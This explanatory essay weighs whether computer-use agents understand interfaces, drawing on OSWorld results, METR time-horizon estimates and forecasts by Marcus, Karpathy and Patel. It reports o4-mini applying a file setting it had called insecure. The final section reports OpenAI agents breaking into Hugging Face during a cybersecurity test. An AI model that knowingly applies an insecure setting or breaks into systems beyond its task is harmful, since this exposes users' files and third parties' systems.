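Agents can fail differently from beginners and still understand the programs they use. Sceptics doubt that they do. As a series of claims, their argument is:

1. A system that understood interfaces would survive trivial changes to them and notice its own errors.
2. Computer-use agents often do neither.
3. They must therefore be matching the screen to patterns learned in training, without understanding it.
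4. More training of the same kind only adds patterns, and real work keeps producing cases that fit none of them, so it won't yield a general agent.

Someone could accept the first three claims and still reject the fourth, for example because they think that enough patterns eventually amount to understanding.

### Who makes the argument?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, comes closest to accepting all four claims. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he described deep learning, the method behind today's models, as shallow, meaning that what a system learns transfers poorly to new situations. One of his examples was a program that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers made small changes, such as moving the paddle to a different height. He thought deep learning would need other methods alongside it, such as explicit symbols and rules.

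Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply a similar argument to computer use. They write that agents trained on demonstrations can't recover when an interface changes because they "never built an internal model of UI dynamics". Their theory comes from cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems. In Ashby's law of requisite variety, *V*(*E*) is the logarithm of the number of states an environment can be in, and *V*(*R*) is the same measure for its controller. The variety left uncontrolled is at least

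*V*(*E*) − *V*(*R*)

If a program can present 1,000 situations that each need a different response, and an agent has only 100 responses, the agent can't handle them all. Wang, Yang and colleagues accept that larger models give an agent more responses, but say that scaling can't fully make up for a limited set of actions or a badly organised memory. They report no experiments, and most of the remedies they propose are changes to the harness.

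Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and led Tesla's self-driving team, is a milder sceptic. In the October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents "can't do computer use" and are weak on anything unlike the material on the internet. But he called the problems tractable and guessed that solving them would take about ten years. His standard was also high, since he meant an agent that one could hire like an employee or intern, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

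The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, raises a different objection in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), arguing that models don't improve with practice on the job. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a single mistake and giving the next student written notes. This objection barely depends on whether agents understand interfaces, since an agent could understand every menu in an accounting program and still never learn how a particular firm likes its invoices filed.

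### Would understanding prevent these failures?

Failure alone doesn't prove a lack of understanding. The students who set OSWorld's human baseline failed more than a quarter of the tasks, though they presumably understood menus and buttons.

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone warned that comparisons between people and machines can mistake a difference in conditions for a difference in competence. Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does under particular conditions. A person who loses track of a long sentence in a noisy room still knows the language. Firestone recommended giving both sides similar limits. For instance, a person who saw only two screenshots would also miss an error message that appeared and vanished between them.

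This distinction could excuse any failure if used carelessly. A better test is to remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the failure disappears. Such tests have had mixed results.

Bang and colleagues call agents' ability to return to an earlier screen "latent rather than absent", because it appeared mainly when the agents were asked to go back. But the request also told the agents that something was wrong, so they didn't have to notice the mistake themselves. Even then, the strongest models sometimes failed to return to the earlier screen. The result suggests that agents can often repair a mistake once someone points it out, but it doesn't show that they can notice one unaided, and the sceptics say both abilities are missing.

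In the double-click test, by contrast, a notice explaining the new rule recovered only a small part of the lost score, so lack of information was evidently not the main obstacle.

In another case, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a file setting was insecure and then applied it. The model had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it, which fits Firestone's distinction. A user whose files are now open to everyone might reasonably not care about the distinction, but it matters more to developers. Better instructions or checks may get a model to use an ability it already has, while a missing ability requires further training.

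### Are agents replaying what they learned?

In Bai and colleagues' test, resizing and moving elements lowered agents' average score by about 15%. Agents that simply replayed sequences of clicks from their training would nearly always fail when a button moved, so these agents must have learned something more general than where to click. The claim that agents carry out fixed sequences may be true of some small models trained on demonstrations, but it is too strong for the best ones.

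Models differ greatly in how far their learning carries over, as the gap between Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax M3 on unfamiliar desktops shows. A single verdict on whether agents' competence is shallow would hide this difference.

Karpathy describes a case where learning didn't carry over. He was writing a small chatbot program and had replaced a standard component, which keeps several processors in step, with his own code. The coding models he tried kept recommending that he put the standard component back. They seemed to have learned the usual way of writing such a program so thoroughly that they misinterpreted his unusual one. An agent that keeps single-clicking a button that needs a double click may have a similar problem. Karpathy suspects that models might cope better with new situations if they had memorised less.

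The training experiments described earlier also lend some support to Ashby's law. The largest single gain in EvoCUA's training came from a fuller set of actions, as Wang, Yang and colleagues would predict. But a modest change to the model and its harness was enough to fix the shortage of actions, so it was hardly a fundamental barrier.

Wang, Yang and colleagues think the easiest improvement would be a monitor that checks an agent's recent actions for loops, such as the same click repeated many times. This wouldn't require changing the model. They haven't tested the idea, but it seems it could help a lot, because an agent can spend most of its 100 steps clicking the wrong spot.

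### Why do agents keep passing tests and then failing new ones?

More training has already helped, which is the best reply to the claim that it won't. Agents passed OSWorld's human baseline within about 20 months, and the kind of failure changed too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that in 2024, OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. On the long workflows of 2026, agents more commonly fail by forgetting requirements and not checking their work, although several models still misread screens often.

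Karpathy worked on an earlier attempt at OpenAI, a project called Universe that included training an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent learned almost nothing because random clicking hardly ever earned a reward. Today's agents get past this because they start from a language model that has already learned a good deal about web pages. This history encourages optimists because an obstacle that stopped an OpenAI team was later overcome. But the solution was starting from a language model, so the history doesn't show that more of the same training would have been enough.

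Sceptics reply that agents fall behind again on each new test, as they did on the long workflows. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives two reasons why progress on tests may make agents look better than they are. Tests have to be cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build tests in areas where progress is coming soon. XLANG Lab partly agrees with the sceptics in *OSWorld 2.0*, where it expects future progress to depend less on larger models or longer budgets than on agents that can keep track of a whole task and catch their own mistakes.

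However, the new workflows are also much longer, and METR's measure of ability is another way to check how much of the fall is due to their length.

### How far behind other kinds of work is computer use?

METR summarises an AI model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. For tasks that can't be passed by guessing, METR's formula is

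*P*(success) = σ(β log₂(*h* / *t*))

where *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The slope β measures how quickly success falls with length. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, or about 1.8 at the average slope of 0.6 that METR found on its software tasks.

In July 2025, METR used this method to compare several kinds of work.

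| Kind of work | Time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Different measure | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon, since length hardly affected success | – |

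Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate. METR warns that its OSWorld estimate is very uncertain, because METR had only overall scores and assumed the slope from its software tasks. It suggests that poor tools for clicking might explain the short horizon on OSWorld, though perhaps not on WebArena.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps updating, still describes similar exponential trends at different levels. The long workflows make a rough update for computer use possible. The median OSWorld task took people 112 seconds, or about 2.6 minutes after METR's adjustment for the tasks people failed, and the median long workflow takes about 96 minutes. If every task had the median length for its test, a model's two scores would be enough to calculate both its horizon and its slope. The slopes are:

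| Model | Short tasks | Long workflows | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 0.77 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 0.79 |

As tasks get longer, the success rates of the Claude and GPT models fall about as fast as they do on METR's software tasks. Their low scores on the long workflows are therefore roughly what you would expect from the extra length, and the reopened gap isn't good evidence that their competence on short tasks was shallow. Length here includes everything that tends to come with it, such as more facts to remember and more chances to skip a check.

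Kimi K2.6's and M3's scores fall faster as tasks get longer. M3's odds of failure were about 63 times higher on the long workflows than on the short tasks, compared with about 20 times for Opus 4.8. This gap suggests that M3's short-task score overstated its general ability, and so do its results on unfamiliar desktops. The sceptics' description therefore fits some models much better than others.

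The same calculation gives Opus 4.8 a horizon of about 19 minutes. Operator's score of 38.1% in January 2025 implies about a minute and a half, so the horizon would have doubled about every four months. METR (2026) found that software horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on software tasks, about 50 times Opus 4.8's horizon for computer use. Computer use seems to have kept pace with software but not caught up.

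These horizons are rough estimates because real tasks vary widely in length, and METR warns of large errors far from a test's median. Claude Opus 5's later score of 44.33% would imply a horizon of about 73 minutes, and its lower score of 31.43% about 37 minutes.

### Do the rare cases ever run out?

Karpathy expects slow progress mainly because of what he calls the "march of nines". He thinks going from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He saw this at Tesla, where about five years of work added perhaps two or three nines. He took a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, but more than a decade later he still considered self-driving unfinished.

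On OSWorld, the best agent's failure rate fell from 87.8% in April 2024 to 9.8% in July 2026, about a ninefold drop in 27 months. If it fell as fast over the next 27 months, agents would complete about 99% of tasks by late 2028. OSWorld could not confirm this, because about a tenth of its tasks may be faulty. On long workflows, the best agent completes less than half, so even 90% is some way off.

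The remaining failures may also be harder to fix one at a time. Suppose 10% of tasks contain something unusual, and each kind of unusual thing appears in one task in 10,000. There would then be 1,000 kinds, and teaching an agent to handle one would raise its completion rate by only 0.01 percentage points. To improve much, the agent would have to learn something that helps with many of them at once. Sceptics doubt that it will, and its poor response to the double-click rule is some evidence for their view.

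In his interview with Karpathy, Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time building basic perception and common sense, and that today's models already have some of both. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of either they get without extra work. METR's figures support Patel's objection. If computer use had improved at the pace of self-driving, its time horizon would have doubled less than once between January 2025 and May 2026. The rough estimate above is that it doubled almost four times.

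How reliable an agent must be also depends on the job. An agent that drafts a report for someone to check can be useful at 90% reliability, but one that pays suppliers probably can't. An agent could also hand unusual cases to a person, and would then only need to recognise them. Current agents ask for help too rarely for this to be dependable.

### Whose predictions have held up?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken invited listeners to hold them accountable. Douglas said he had expected agents to be a little better at computer use by then, but called the shortfall a "temporary lapse". The table compares predictions from both sides with results up to December 2026. Marcus's prediction comes from his list for 2025.

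| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2025 | Much promotion of agents, but little reliability outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Broadly right |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Coding agents do close to a junior engineer's day of work | May 2026 | Roughly right on METR's tests |
| Douglas and Bricken, as Patel reports | Reliable computer-use agents that can do someone's taxes | End of 2026 | Probably wrong |
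| Patel, June 2025 | The tax forecast will fail | End of 2026 | Probably right |
| METR, July 2025 | Fields with horizons of seconds or minutes may grow towards days or weeks | Mid-2030 | On course |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes | 2028 | Open |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade until agents can work like employees | About 2035 | Open |

The coding prediction did well, but a 16-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that METR compares to work for a new hire or outside contractor who doesn't know the project. It doesn't mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for two days.

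The tax forecast was much more demanding than it sounds. Patel describes an agent that would search the user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, and decide which costs were business expenses. It would ask the user about doubtful cases and then submit the tax return. The nearest published equivalent is the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, which also involves receipts, a form and a question for the user. The best agents are still far from reliable, completing fewer than half of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*. An agent may well have completed somebody's tax return in 2026, but a single success would not meet the forecast.

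Patel's reasons for doubting the forecast have done less well than the doubt itself. He expected three things to slow progress:

- **Long attempts.** A model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. This still seems right. At Opus 4.8's price of about $72 per workflow, eight practice attempts at one task would cost nearly $580, though a developer would pay less to run its own model.
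- **Little training data.** There was no large collection of recorded computer use. Developers have since reduced this problem with model-generated tasks and tutorial videos.
- **Slow research.** Simple-looking ideas had taken years to work in practice. On short tasks, however, the best verified score rose from 56.0% to 90.2% in the year after July 2025.

He also compared computer use in 2025 to language models at the GPT-2 stage, four years before GPT-4. Four years from his essay would be mid-2029, so his even odds for 2028 allow for somewhat faster progress.

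METR's prediction is on course even if growth slows. If a 19-minute horizon doubled every seven months from May 2026, it would reach about 44 hours, roughly a working week, by mid-2030.

Optimistic predictions have been more accurate for short tasks than for whole jobs. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Karpathy that missing context and the details of computer use were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence, and that much of this looked quickly solvable. Agents did quickly get better at clicking and finding controls, but keeping track of context over hundreds of steps has proved harder. The *AI 2027* forecast for OSWorld, which came true a few months late, also concerned short tasks.

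### Does unreliable mean harmless?

Users need an agent to succeed nearly every time, but a harmful attempt may need to succeed only once. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI and METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreliable agent can also cause harm by mistake, for example by deleting the wrong files or paying the wrong supplier. Evidence that an agent's competence is shallow is therefore no reason to give it more access.
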